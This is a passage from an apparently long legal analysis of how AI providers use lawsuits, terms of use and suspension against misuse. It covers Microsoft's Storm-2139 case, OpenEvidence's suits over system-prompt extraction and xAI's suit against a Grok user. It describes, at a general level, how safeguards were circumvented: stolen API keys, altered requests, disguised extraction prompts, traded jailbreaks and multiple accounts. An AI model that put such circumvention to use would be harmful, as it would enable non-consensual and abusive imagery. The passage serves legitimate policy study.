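If a customer with a valid, paid-up account had used the same software to make the same images, Microsoft would have no tortious interference claim, because no other customer's account would have been drained. The racketeering claim would lose both of the frauds it depends on. The trespass and computer-misuse claims would become doubtful, since Microsoft had given this customer access. Microsoft would have to argue that breaking the terms made the access unauthorised, a disputed question that also comes up in OpenEvidence's lawsuits. The trademark claim might survive, and Microsoft could add a claim for breach of contract.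 Its only other claim would be under section 1201, where only the weaker half of its argument would still apply.

The stronger half of the circumvention claim concerns the API keys. An API key fits the statutory definition of an access control as well as a password does, and Microsoft repeats the statute's wording almost exactly. The claim could still fail, because many courts do not treat using a borrowed password as circumvention, and a stolen key is a valid credential until the provider cancels it. Microsoft has a partial answer, because it also alleges conduct that goes beyond entering a borrowed password. It says the group's software altered the requests so that images went to an address the user chose instead of the one the real customer had specified.

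The weaker half of Microsoft's argument is that its filtering software is itself a copyrighted work, and that bypassing the filters gave the defendants access to parts of the Azure software otherwise closed to them. But the defendants only made those parts run on Microsoft's computers and return an image, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as access to a copyrighted work. The Register's main objection, that a filter has no key, would also remain.

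Section 1201 was still attractive to Microsoft because it allows damages without proof of loss. Microsoft asserted at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, which would come to between $500,000 and $6.25 million in damages, and it made a similar request for trafficking. Under the computer-misuse statute, it had to allege a loss of at least $5,000 within a year and then prove its damages. It said its staff and lawyers had spent months on the investigation.

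### Seizing a domain

When Microsoft cannot find the people behind an attack, its lawyers ask a court for control of the infrastructure those people rely on. Microsoft had used this method against malware networks for years before it sued the Storm-2139 group.

A company called a registry keeps the master record of where a website's domain name leads, and it can point the name somewhere else without the holder's consent. Microsoft asked for a domain ending in .net, whose registry, Verisign, is based in Virginia. An American court can therefore cut off a website run from another continent without knowing who runs it.

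Microsoft filed its complaint under seal, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, and the court unsealed it in January 2025. Secrecy matters in such cases because defendants who learn of a seizure in advance can move their operation. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists Michael Nachmanoff as the judge. The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, and Microsoft took over the site.

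According to a Microsoft spokesperson in CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, the company then redirected the domain's traffic to its own servers, where investigators could analyse it. The court also allowed Microsoft to gather evidence earlier than usual and to preserve what was on the computers hosting the group's systems. Microsoft could not have done any of this by suspending an account.

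Seizure works only if the attacker has something to seize. It could help against a hostile document that sends stolen files to a fixed web address, since a court could order someone to take control of that address. But it would not stop the job candidate with the doctored CV, because the hidden instruction needs no server.

### Names, recriminations and referrals

In February 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company had also identified two people in the United States but kept their names out of the filing. One of them, in Illinois, had been a defendant in the original complaint. Microsoft dropped its claims against that person to avoid complications if prosecutors brought a criminal case.

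The group reacted to the seizure almost at once. Members speculated in their own channels about who the unnamed defendants were, and some posted personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed those lawyers to blame somebody else. The *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2025) adds that some users went silent and that whistleblowers helped the investigation by naming key figures.

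Microsoft described this as evidence of "a powerful deterrent impact". The reaction does show that members thought they might be caught, which is the p in the deterrence inequality, and such visible evidence of this is unusual. But frightened messages are weak evidence that people stopped, particularly when the company that brought the lawsuit is the one reporting them. The penalty also varies with where someone lives. A developer in Britain has more reason to fear an American judgment or a police investigation than one in Iran.

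In March 2025, Microsoft sent criminal referrals to the US Justice Department, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol. A referral gives the authorities evidence and asks them to consider a case, but they decide whether to prosecute. Microsoft's list of its operations, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, includes entries up to June 2026. For Storm-2139, which Microsoft also calls FizzDogg, the list reports only the seizure. Other entries report arrests in Nigeria after an operation against one phishing service, and an Egyptian court's sentences of two to three years in prison for members of another group.

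Microsoft's published accounts of the Storm-2139 case mention neither a default judgment nor a ruling on whether bypassing a content filter violates section 1201. The early orders do not resolve the section 1201 question, because a court can grant a preliminary injunction if the plaintiff is likely to win on one claim, and the computer-misuse claim could have been enough by itself.

Cases like this often end without the defendants contesting them. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), a federal court in New York granted Microsoft a default judgment on several claims and made its preliminary injunction permanent. A court generally enters a default judgment when defendants fail to respond, and it accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. If the Storm-2139 defendants do not respond, Microsoft could win in the same way. That win would give other providers little help against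 a customer who contested the case.

### What stopped the images

Microsoft says the abuse of the stolen Azure keys lasted from July to September 2024 and would have gone on longer if the company had not cancelled and replaced the keys. It filed suit three months later, so the lawsuit did not end the abuse.

Cancelling the keys did not stop the group immediately. Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, writes in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the company revoked the group's access "upon discovery". But the complaint describes more than seven weeks of fraudulent traffic, from 26 July until at least 17 September. The group had keys from several customers, so Microsoft may have had to find and replace them a few at a time.

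Masada also says that Microsoft added countermeasures and safeguards against the activity it had seen. In *Microsoft targets AI deepfake cybercrime network in lawsuit*, a spokesperson told TechTarget that work on content filtering and monitoring was continuing. Neither gave a failure rate before or after the changes, so it is hard to tell how much the repaired filters would slow the next group with a stolen key.

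The lawsuit could achieve things that cancelling keys could not. The group's members were still communicating about the scheme in January 2025, months after they lost the Azure keys, and Microsoft thought they would probably start again if they obtained new ones. They had also adapted their tools for other companies' AI services. Microsoft could not cancel Google's keys, for example, but seizing a domain that the group used to coordinate may have protected Google's customers as well as Microsoft's. The seizure did not delete copies of the software that people had already downloaded.

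Microsoft's reports do not measure the effect on Storm-2139, but they give figures for a larger operation. In 2023 the company obtained a court order against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool that ransomware gangs misuse. After the first seizures, it sent hosting companies more than 238,000 abuse and takedown notices. Microsoft reports that the average number of servers controlling the pirated copies fell by 68%, and that their average lifespan fell from 49 days to 18. The number of servers began to rise again from March 2025. This suggests that seizure can suppress an operation for as long as somebody keeps up the work, which is useful but falls far short of preventing it by design. When Microsoft announced the Storm-2139 suit, the security writer Bruce Schneier doubted that it would matter in the end but welcomed it (*Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking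 as a Service” Scheme*, 2025).

Revoking credentials can also fail when attackers can easily get more. internetcases' *Computer Crime* describes a May 2026 ruling in another Microsoft lawsuit, against people who sold digital certificates that make software look trustworthy. Microsoft had revoked more than 200 certificates the previous October, but the defendants carried on, using shell companies and forged identity documents to pass identity checks. The court treated this as a reason to let Microsoft seize their domain.

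The easiest way to limit the misuse of stolen API keys is probably to make a copied key less useful. Microsoft already advised customers to replace keys regularly or, for important systems, to use its identity service instead, which can tie access to a user's role. But key-based access was still the default for most Azure services when Microsoft amended its complaint. Changing that default could have kept many of the group's users from reaching the image filters, though it would not have made the filters harder to fool.

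## OpenEvidence's lawsuits over extracted system prompts

In 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued three competitors, accusing them of trying to extract its chatbot's system prompt. These defendants were easier to sue than the Storm-2139 group, because they were known companies and OpenEvidence could argue that they had accepted its terms. OpenEvidence dropped one lawsuit and settled the other two, so no court made a final ruling on whether prompt extraction is illegal. But in January 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts allowed claims for computer misuse and breach of contract to go ahead.

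### Fifteen minutes in November

OpenEvidence's chatbot answers clinical questions using medical research. Members of the public can ask two questions a week, and a model trained on less data answers them. Healthcare professionals can use the full version free and without limit, but they must register with a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number that a US government agency issues to healthcare providers.

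According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), Louis Mullie, a co-founder of the Montreal company Pathway Medical, registered for OpenEvidence in September 2024 with the National Provider Identifier of a medical professional in Florida. That November, Mullie allegedly entered dozens of prompts asking for the system prompt, often disguised as medical questions. OpenEvidence sent Pathway a cease-and-desist letter on 19 December and says that Pathway then tried to regain access. OpenEvidence sued Pathway and Mullie in February 2025.

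Pathway moved to dismiss the case that June. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) described a single 15-minute chat by a licensed Canadian doctor who had no NPI but had registered under his real name. Pathway added that OpenEvidence's technical lead had opened a Pathway account while posing as a physician.

The two companies also disagreed about whether the chatbot had revealed anything. Pathway's lawyers wrote that it had answered every attempt by saying, in one form or another, that the question was out of scope. OpenEvidence quoted Mullie's prompts in its complaint but not the replies. It alleged only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they suspect but cannot yet show, that Pathway had obtained some or all of the system prompt. OpenEvidence had a log of the prompts and would presumably have quoted a reply that revealed the system prompt.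 The guardrail therefore probably worked in that chat, but one person's attempts are weak evidence of how often it would fail.

OpenEvidence sued Doximity, which runs an online network for American doctors, and Veracity Health in June 2025. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI* reported a stronger allegation against Doximity, that its prompts had exposed the rules of OpenEvidence's chatbot and that it had used those rules to speed up work on its own products.

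### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

A trade-secret claim does not require a contract, so a provider can bring one against people who never accepted its terms. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means. Finally, the owner must show that somebody acquired, disclosed or used it improperly.

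OpenEvidence said that only a few employees could see the system prompt, and that all employees and consultants signed confidentiality agreements. It had also encrypted its code, trained the model to resist extraction, and banned accounts used to attempt it.

Pathway replied that OpenEvidence had never identified the secret. It had called its system prompt a "blueprint", a "brain" and a "crown jewel", but had not shown the text to the court, even under seal. Pathway also argued that an attempt to acquire a secret is not misappropriation. That argument is strong against a demand for damages but weaker against one for an injunction, because the Act also lets courts prevent threatened misappropriation.

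The Act does not treat reverse engineering as improper. A company may buy a rival's product and take it apart to see how it works, and questioning a chatbot could be the equivalent for software that runs on someone else's computers. Pathway did not make this argument in its motion, but it had earlier compared Mullie's prompts to benchmarking, the ordinary practice of testing a competitor's product. OpenEvidence accepted that benchmarking was legitimate, likening it to a soda maker tasting a rival's drink, but compared prompt extraction to sneaking onto the rival's premises to get the recipe.

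The comparison fits the NPI better than the prompts. Mullie typed the prompts into OpenEvidence's own question box, which is hard to describe as sneaking in. But registering with another person's NPI looks like misrepresentation, which the Act lists among improper means. A competitor who asked the same questions under a real name, using the free public version, could argue much more strongly that this was reverse engineering. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reported that lawyers and law professors found the trade-secret claim the most interesting part of the case.

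### Computer misuse and the open website

OpenEvidence's claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depended on whether breaking a rule on computer use makes the access unauthorised. The Supreme Court answered part of that question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work.

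The Court held that Van Buren had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to obtain that record and his reason for obtaining it did not matter under the statute. Under the Court's gates-up-or-down test, a person either may or may not enter a computer, and the same applies to each area inside it, such as a file or database. The Court left open whether a contract can lower a gate or only a technical barrier can.

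hiQ's software collected information from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could read without logging in, and LinkedIn told hiQ to stop. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court in California concluded that this probably was not access "without authorization", even after LinkedIn's warning. The court was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so this was not a final judgment, and courts in Massachusetts do not have to follow it. A lower court later found, however, that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

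Pathway relied on *hiQ* to argue that OpenEvidence's website was public and therefore outside the statute, but Mullie did not use the public version. That version allows only two questions a week, so dozens of prompts would have taken months, and it runs on a different model. Registration therefore restricted access, but only weakly. Anyone can look up a doctor's NPI in a free government directory, so entering one doesn't prove that the user is that doctor.

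The model's refusal to disclose its system prompt could be a second gate. OpenEvidence meant to keep the prompt from every user, including genuine doctors, so it resembles an area of the computer that is off limits to everyone who uses it. But the gates in *Van Buren* are either up or down, and a guardrail that stops most prompts but lets a few through doesn't fit that description well.

Pathway also cited *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same California appeals court wrote that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the statute. The case also helps OpenEvidence, because the court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after a cease-and-desist letter. If Pathway did come back after OpenEvidence's letter, that visit would be easier to call unauthorised than the chat in November.

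The companies also disagreed about loss. OpenEvidence said it had spent well over $5,000 investigating and blocking accounts. Pathway answered that the statute covers technological harm, such as corrupted files or a slowed service, and that blocking a competitor is not such harm.

*Van Buren* is harder to apply to someone who hides an instruction in a document, because that person never logs in. A court might still find unauthorised access, reasoning that the person had no permission and used the assistant as a tool.

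### Who agreed to the terms

OpenEvidence's terms forbid users to impersonate anyone or to "circumvent any protective technological measure". If the terms bound Mullie, registering with another person's NPI was probably a breach, regardless of the chatbot's later responses. OpenEvidence also alleged that Mullie had acted for Pathway, which would make Pathway responsible too.

Pathway argued that no one had agreed to OpenEvidence's terms. The terms apply to everyone who uses the service, registered or not, but the website did not ask unregistered users to accept them. Lawyers call this arrangement browsewrap, and Pathway argued that Massachusetts law does not enforce it. This would be a good defence for someone who had used the public version, but it helps Mullie less because OpenEvidence alleged that he had accepted the terms by signing up for an account.

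Pathway also argued that OpenEvidence had suffered no harm, since the conversation "went nowhere". Claims for damages over failed attacks usually have this weakness, and better guardrails add to it by preventing more of the harm. OpenEvidence also asked for a permanent injunction against further breaches, which is a realistic remedy against a named competitor.

### Section 1201 again

OpenEvidence claimed that its copyrighted works included its software and the chatbot's answers, and that access to them was controlled by passwords, the NPI requirement, account bans and the model's built-in refusals. The refusals resemble the measure that NTIA had wanted the Copyright Office to recognise, and neither has a key that grants access.

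Pathway cited the Register's 2024 recommendation and a Massachusetts ruling that unauthorised use of a valid password is not circumvention. It also quoted a 2004 appeals decision that section 1201 does not cover a measure that "leaves another route wide open", and argued that the public version was such a route. It further argued that a failed attempt is not circumvention.

The last argument is persuasive for the system prompt if the chatbot never disclosed it, but less so for the full version of the product, which Mullie did reach. OpenEvidence's best argument under section 1201 was therefore about the registration form, as Microsoft's was about its API keys. The rulings on borrowed passwords could undermine both arguments.

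### How the cases ended

Doximity bought Pathway in July 2025, while OpenEvidence was suing both companies. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence then dropped the Pathway case without prejudice, which left it free to sue again. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity case.

OpenEvidence and Veracity settled their case at about the same time. OpenEvidence's lawyers told a federal court in California about the settlement on 31 October, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). The terms were not immediately available.

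The Doximity case went further. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025) described it as a trade-secrets lawsuit, but OpenEvidence changed its claims when it added Pathway as a defendant in October. In its quarterly report to investors, Doximity (2026) listed the new claims as computer misuse, breach of contract, unjust enrichment and trespass to chattels (here, interfering with OpenEvidence's computers). The list contains no trade-secret or section 1201 claim, and none of the four claims required OpenEvidence to prove that its system prompt was a secret.

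On 22 January 2026 the court dismissed the trespass claim and allowed the other three to proceed. It also let Doximity continue with counterclaims including false advertising and defamation. OpenEvidence still had to prove its allegations. The survival of the computer-misuse claim is encouraging for providers, but they cannot tell from the result alone whether extraction prompts would support such a claim without the impersonation.

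The companies paused the case for mediation in June. Hughes (2026) reported on 20 October in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* that they had settled, ending the last of the three lawsuits.

### Can a chatbot keep a trade secret?

OpenEvidence's trade-secret claim had faced a problem whether or not its chatbot disclosed the system prompt. If the chatbot had refused every request, that would have been good evidence that the company had protected the prompt, but Pathway would have acquired nothing. If the chatbot had disclosed the prompt, OpenEvidence would have had a loss to sue over, but Pathway could have argued that giving a secret to a product that discloses it on request does not protect it. Troutman (2025), a law firm, asked whether details that a model "freely provides" can still be a trade secret.

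They probably can in some cases, because the law requires reasonable measures, not perfect ones. In a well-known case from 1970, photographers flew over a chemical plant that DuPont was still building and took pictures of equipment that the finished plant would have hidden. A federal appeals court held that this was an improper way to learn DuPont's process. It did not expect the company to put a roof over the construction site to prevent it.

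A trade-secret claim would depend largely on how hard the system prompt was to extract. If any user can get it by asking once, competitors can readily ascertain it, and a clause in the terms of service would do little to make it secret. If extraction takes a false identity and hundreds of carefully disguised prompts, the owner has a much better case. Technical protections that fail less often should therefore help a provider more under trade-secret law than under section 1201. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a legal guide, notes that the Pathway case did not settle what counts as "readily ascertainable".

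A defendant could still argue that a valuable secret does not belong in a system prompt. OpenEvidence itself explained in its complaint that the system prompt and the user's words reach the model "as a single command", and it quoted IBM on how hard it is to identify malicious instructions reliably. A company that knows this and still puts its most valuable methods in the system prompt takes an avoidable risk. It could instead keep them in ordinary software that the model calls for results, so the model would have no secret text to repeat.

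Companies also disagree about whether system prompts need protecting. Pathway pointed out that Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude products. A court would have to look at what was in OpenEvidence's prompt, which the company had not disclosed.

The contract claim depends much less on technical protections. Although a clause against circumventing protective measures is of little use if the product has none, a clause against impersonation applies even if the chatbot discloses its system prompt to everyone who asks. OpenEvidence could rely on the impersonation clause because it knew whose account had sent the prompts.

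## xAI's lawsuit against a Grok user

Unlike OpenEvidence, which enforced its terms against business rivals, xAI sued an individual Grok user. Its suit, filed on 14 July 2026, accuses him of breaking its terms by making illegal sexual images. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as apparently the first case an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) more cautiously calls it "one of the first". At the time, xAI was itself a defendant in several lawsuits over similar images, in which the plaintiffs blame the company for releasing Grok without adequate guardrails.

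### The complaint

xAI filed its 12-page complaint in a federal court in Texas. Police in South Carolina had arrested the defendant in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. According to Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, xAI alleges that he opened several accounts and used "misleading prompts" to get past Grok's built-in safeguards.

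Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* quotes the complaint at length. In those passages, xAI spells out two breaches of its terms, which forbid using Grok to violate people's privacy or to sexualise children. Both breaches concern the images themselves, so xAI could prove them without showing that it had any safeguards, let alone adequate ones. Winning the case would therefore not show that its safeguards were adequate. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* found it unclear what those safeguards were, and reported that xAI described Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control".

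According to Quartz (2026), xAI wants the court to declare that the defendant broke its terms, permanently bar him from Grok and award damages. Unlike a suspension alone, a court-ordered ban would put him at risk of contempt if he returned, but xAI would still have to recognise him if he opened another account.

Damages will be harder to get. xAI says the defendant exposed it to "significant legal risk and reputational damage", but it would have to separate the harm he did to its reputation from the harm done by worldwide news coverage of other people's images.

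xAI also relies on an indemnity clause, in which users promise to cover its costs if other people make claims against it. Techdirt saw no sign that the defendant's victims had sued xAI, so there may not yet have been much to cover. An indemnity is also worth only as much as the user can pay. If Texas law governs the contract, xAI may face another difficulty, because Texas courts generally won't make one party pay for the other's negligence unless the contract expressly provides for it. The clause quoted in the complaint does not mention negligence by xAI.

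The same clause also covers claims related to a user's "access to or use of the Services", whether or not the user broke any rule, so it makes no exception for the recruiter with the doctored CV.

News reports on the lawsuit describe only the complaint and mention no ruling or response from the defendant. A default judgment would leave the harder questions about xAI's terms unanswered.

### Grok's images and the missing safeguards

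In December 2025, xAI let all users of the social network X generate and edit images with Grok. People soon used it to make sexual images of others without their consent. *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General, cites an analysis that found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one 24-hour period. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and other countries opened investigations.

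Elon Musk, who controls xAI, first responded with a warning to users, posting on 6 January 2026 that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". xAI put a screenshot of the post at the start of its July complaint.

xAI then added technical restrictions. On 8 January, it limited the image feature on X to paying users. This probably reduced the number of images and made the remaining users easier to identify and punish, since they had given payment details. But it did not make Grok more likely to refuse a request. Virginia later said in a lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

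Later that month, X announced changes to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. This restriction did apply to the images themselves. According to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), Virginia alleges that X's statements about the changes were false or misleading because people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. The state also alleges that users openly traded jailbreak prompts and that Musk's companies were slow to respond.

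The people suing xAI say that the company could have prevented much of this. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) describes a proposed class action, filed in California on 23 January, that accuses xAI of failing to implement safeguards. Open Class Actions' *Class Action Filed Against xAI* lists four that were allegedly missing or inadequate:

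- testing by outside experts before release
- filters on users' prompts
- instructions in the system prompt to refuse such requests
- classifiers that check each image before the user sees it

Virginia similarly argues that most major developers had designed their products to prevent such images, while Grok's published system prompt included the instruction to "assume good intent". If other companies had working safeguards, xAI could probably have had them too. But both the Virginia and Oregon lawsuits draw heavily on news investigations, and the courts have not yet tested their evidence. The list of safeguards and the comparison with other developers also don't establish how many of the images better guardrails would have stopped.

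The two states sued Musk's companies under state consumer-protection laws on 23 November. Virginia accuses the companies of "misrepresenting that they implemented and enforced safeguards" and wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. A provider's terms may promise users very little about security, but its public claims about safeguards could come close to a guarantee, because a state may be able to penalise the provider if those claims are false.

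xAI, which has since become SpaceXSI, answered that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It said that it takes action against their accounts and notifies the police. The two positions are compatible, since a user can be guilty of a crime that a better filter would have prevented. Techdirt, which generally thinks that users should be liable rather than platforms, still objected to xAI's lawsuit because Musk had joined in the trend by asking Grok for an edited image of himself.

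### Whether the victims agreed to the terms

Providers also rely on their terms when others sue them. OpenAI has cited its terms as a defence in the Raine lawsuit, and Musk's companies have used theirs to try to choose which court hears the case.

KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports on a proposed class action by four people who say that Grok made sexual images of them. xAI wants to move the case from California to Texas, where X's terms require users to sue. xAI says that three of the plaintiffs each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about the updated terms and kept using their accounts.

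The plaintiffs' lawyers answer that xAI has not produced screenshots of the sign-up screens or specified which plaintiff saw which screen. One of the three plaintiffs opened his account in 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to later versions. Three judges in the same district have enforced X's Texas clause, but Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that courts are "inconsistent on this issue" and that much depends on the design of the screen.

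The complaint does not allege that the fourth plaintiff uses X. She says someone else used Grok to make images of her. Under the doctrine of privity, it is difficult to see how that person's agreement with the company could bind her. Victims of AI misuse are often in this position.

xAI had sued over its terms before July, too. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) describes its case against a woman who had sued it in New York over images Grok made of her. xAI claims that she broke its terms by suing there instead of in Texas, and her lawyers call its lawsuit "jurisdictional bullying". That case concerns where she sued. The July complaint was therefore not xAI's first attempt to enforce its terms in court, although it may have been the first by any AI company over images that a user had made.

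### The European ban on nudification systems

European law now makes prevention the provider's responsibility. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the EU's AI Act, mainly to simplify it. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported that, after the outrage over Grok, lawmakers and member states agreed in May 2026 to include a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, has applied since 2 December 2026.

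The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) summarised the provisional agreement, which bars companies from putting a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent people from making it. Another part of the ban applies to deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system under their own authority.

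The requirement for reasonable safety measures matters most for general-purpose products such as Grok. A company can't avoid it by saying that it built the product for something else. The company would also struggle to argue that a clause in its terms of service is enough, since the measures have to prevent the content, not just forbid it.

The word "reasonable" leaves room for failure, so a provider with good filters might comply even if a determined user occasionally got past them. This standard is closer to a measured failure rate than to a property that holds by design, although the summary gives no rate. Regulators and courts will have to decide how often a measure can fail before it stops being reasonable, and they will probably compare it with what other companies have achieved. That comparison would hurt a provider that lacked filters its competitors already had.

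The ban does little about private users, because the Act's general definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Criminal law is the main recourse against someone who makes these images at home. Companies that engage in practices the Act prohibits can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is much more than a provider could recover from a typical user.

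### Henderson and Lemley's case against the terms

A year before xAI sued its user, Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley had questioned whether such a lawsuit could succeed. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), they pointed out that users constantly broke AI companies' terms, yet no model creator had gone beyond suspending some accounts to seek monetary penalties or an injunction. Henderson and Lemley thought this was probably because the terms might not hold up in court.

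They first argue that AI companies have much less to license than ordinary software companies do. A software company normally owns the copyright in its program, so it can license the program on conditions, and anyone who copies it without permission may be liable even without having signed a contract. AI companies generally claim no ownership of what their models produce, and under current law they probably couldn't own it. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, may be purely functional, and copyright does not protect purely functional things. Most of the training data belongs to other people. The companies may own their code, but they mostly don't distribute it.

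Without copyright, a provider has to rely on its contract. Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. Suppose a provider's terms forbid users to train a competing model on its outputs, and nobody owns the copyright in those outputs. A court might conclude that the provider is using a contract to control material that copyright law leaves free for anyone to copy. Henderson and Lemley compare this to a dictionary publisher telling readers how they may use a word they looked up. Courts in different parts of the country disagree about how far preemption goes.

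They also question whether website terms always form a contract, and how far a contract applies once a user passes an output to someone else. They expect section 1201 and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to give providers limited help. The Copyright Office's reasoning supports their view of section 1201. The Massachusetts ruling for OpenEvidence gives providers slightly more hope on computer misuse, though that case also involved an alleged false identity.

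Even if the contract is enforceable, the provider still has to prove its own loss. When someone misuses a model, the people in the images or the targets of a scam suffer most of the harm, and the provider can't collect damages for that harm.

xAI's lawsuit avoids several of these difficulties. The defendant allegedly used Grok on xAI's own computers, under an account he had opened, so xAI doesn't have to show that it owns the images or the model. It can say that it offered a service on certain conditions. Preemption also looks less threatening, because a promise not to violate people's privacy has little to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley themselves thought that restrictions on harmful uses stood a better chance than restrictions on competition.

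Their observation that no model creator had gone to court is now out of date. OpenEvidence had already cast some doubt on it in 2025 by suing Pathway for breach of contract, although that was a dispute between competitors over a system prompt. xAI has sought damages and an injunction over the kind of misuse that acceptable-use policies most often target. The lack of lawsuits by other providers is therefore weaker evidence that they all consider their terms unenforceable.

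It is still unclear whether the terms are enforceable, and this case may not settle much. xAI chose a defendant who faces serious criminal charges, and its claims concern conduct that the law already forbids. Even if xAI wins, a user who jailbreaks a chatbot to write lawful fiction, or a researcher who does so to test it, could still raise most of Henderson and Lemley's objections. The case also adds little deterrence, because someone who is not deterred by the threat of prison is unlikely to worry about being sued for breach of contract.

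Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful and restrict those. They think there are good reasons not to enforce many of the providers' terms, which can discourage honest research and limit competition. They accept that this leaves providers with fewer tools, and they don't expect engineering to replace them fully. A phishing email can look just like an innocent one, so a filter that sees only the text can't reliably tell them apart. Policymakers have sometimes assumed that the terms work. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires certain terms to accompany models.

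### Account suspension

Few breaches are worth a lawsuit, so providers mostly rely on suspending accounts. In its complaint, xAI says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. It says the reports led to at least 244 arrests.

That is roughly one arrest for every 300 reports. The ratio probably understates the eventual effect, since investigations take time and police may make more arrests later. Still, 244 arrests are a far more serious consequence than any AI company has obtained through its terms alone. They came from detecting the abuse and reporting it to the authorities, neither of which required xAI to bring a breach-of-contract claim.

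At 6,700 images an hour, the total would be about 160,000 in a day, more than twice the number of reports xAI made in roughly half a year. Many sexually suggestive images are legal, and one report can cover many images, so this comparison doesn't show how much abuse xAI missed. Calculating a detection rate would require knowing the total number of violations, perhaps by checking a random sample of Grok's output.

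The number of reports is also a poor measure of their quality. Michigan Public (2026) reported that new plaintiffs joined a class action against xAI on the day the company sued its user. They allege that xAI gave the authorities too little information about a suspected perpetrator. According to Techdirt, they allege in the complaint that this person made more than 7,000 images with Grok. xAI did send a report, but allegedly left out the generated images and did not respond when police asked for them and for IP address information. If the allegations are true, detection came too late to prevent most of the harm, and the report was less useful than it should have been.

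A provider has to notice a violation before it can suspend anyone, and it usually needs software to do so because there are too many conversations for people to read. This software may be much the same as a guardrail, since a classifier that recognises a forbidden image can block it, alert a reviewer, or both. If a jailbreak disguises the request well enough to fool that classifier, the provider may lose the chance both to stop the image and to punish the user.

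Monitoring after the event allows more time for analysis than a filter, which has to respond before the user gets impatient. It can also look for patterns across weeks of use, which helps because one prompt may be ambiguous when fifty similar ones are not. But closer monitoring means that the provider reads more of its users' private conversations, and Stanford CRFM warned that enforcement could lead to privacy violations or make models refuse more harmless requests.

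Opening several accounts also weakens suspension, as xAI says its defendant did. In the earlier example, an attacker had about a 17% chance of succeeding before losing the account. If the attacker can open five accounts one after another, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.168)^5 ≈ 60%.

With ten accounts it is about 84%. To keep suspension effective, a provider has to make new accounts hard to get, for example by checking identity or payment details. The contract then depends on another technical measure, which also makes the service less convenient for everyone else.

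Providers have published little about how they enforce their policies. Stanford CRFM reported that all ten leading developers in a 2023 survey disclosed which uses they permitted and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced these rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. A review of 30 developers' policies also found little information about enforcement. Some companies, including Anthropic and Google, now describe their procedures in more detail, but these descriptions do not show how many violations the procedures catch.

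The law did not require much more when Stanford CRFM reviewed it in 2024. The EU's AI Act required providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable-use policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models, but it did not require them to enforce those policies. China went further, requiring providers to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or suspending the service.

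### When the provider gives the model away

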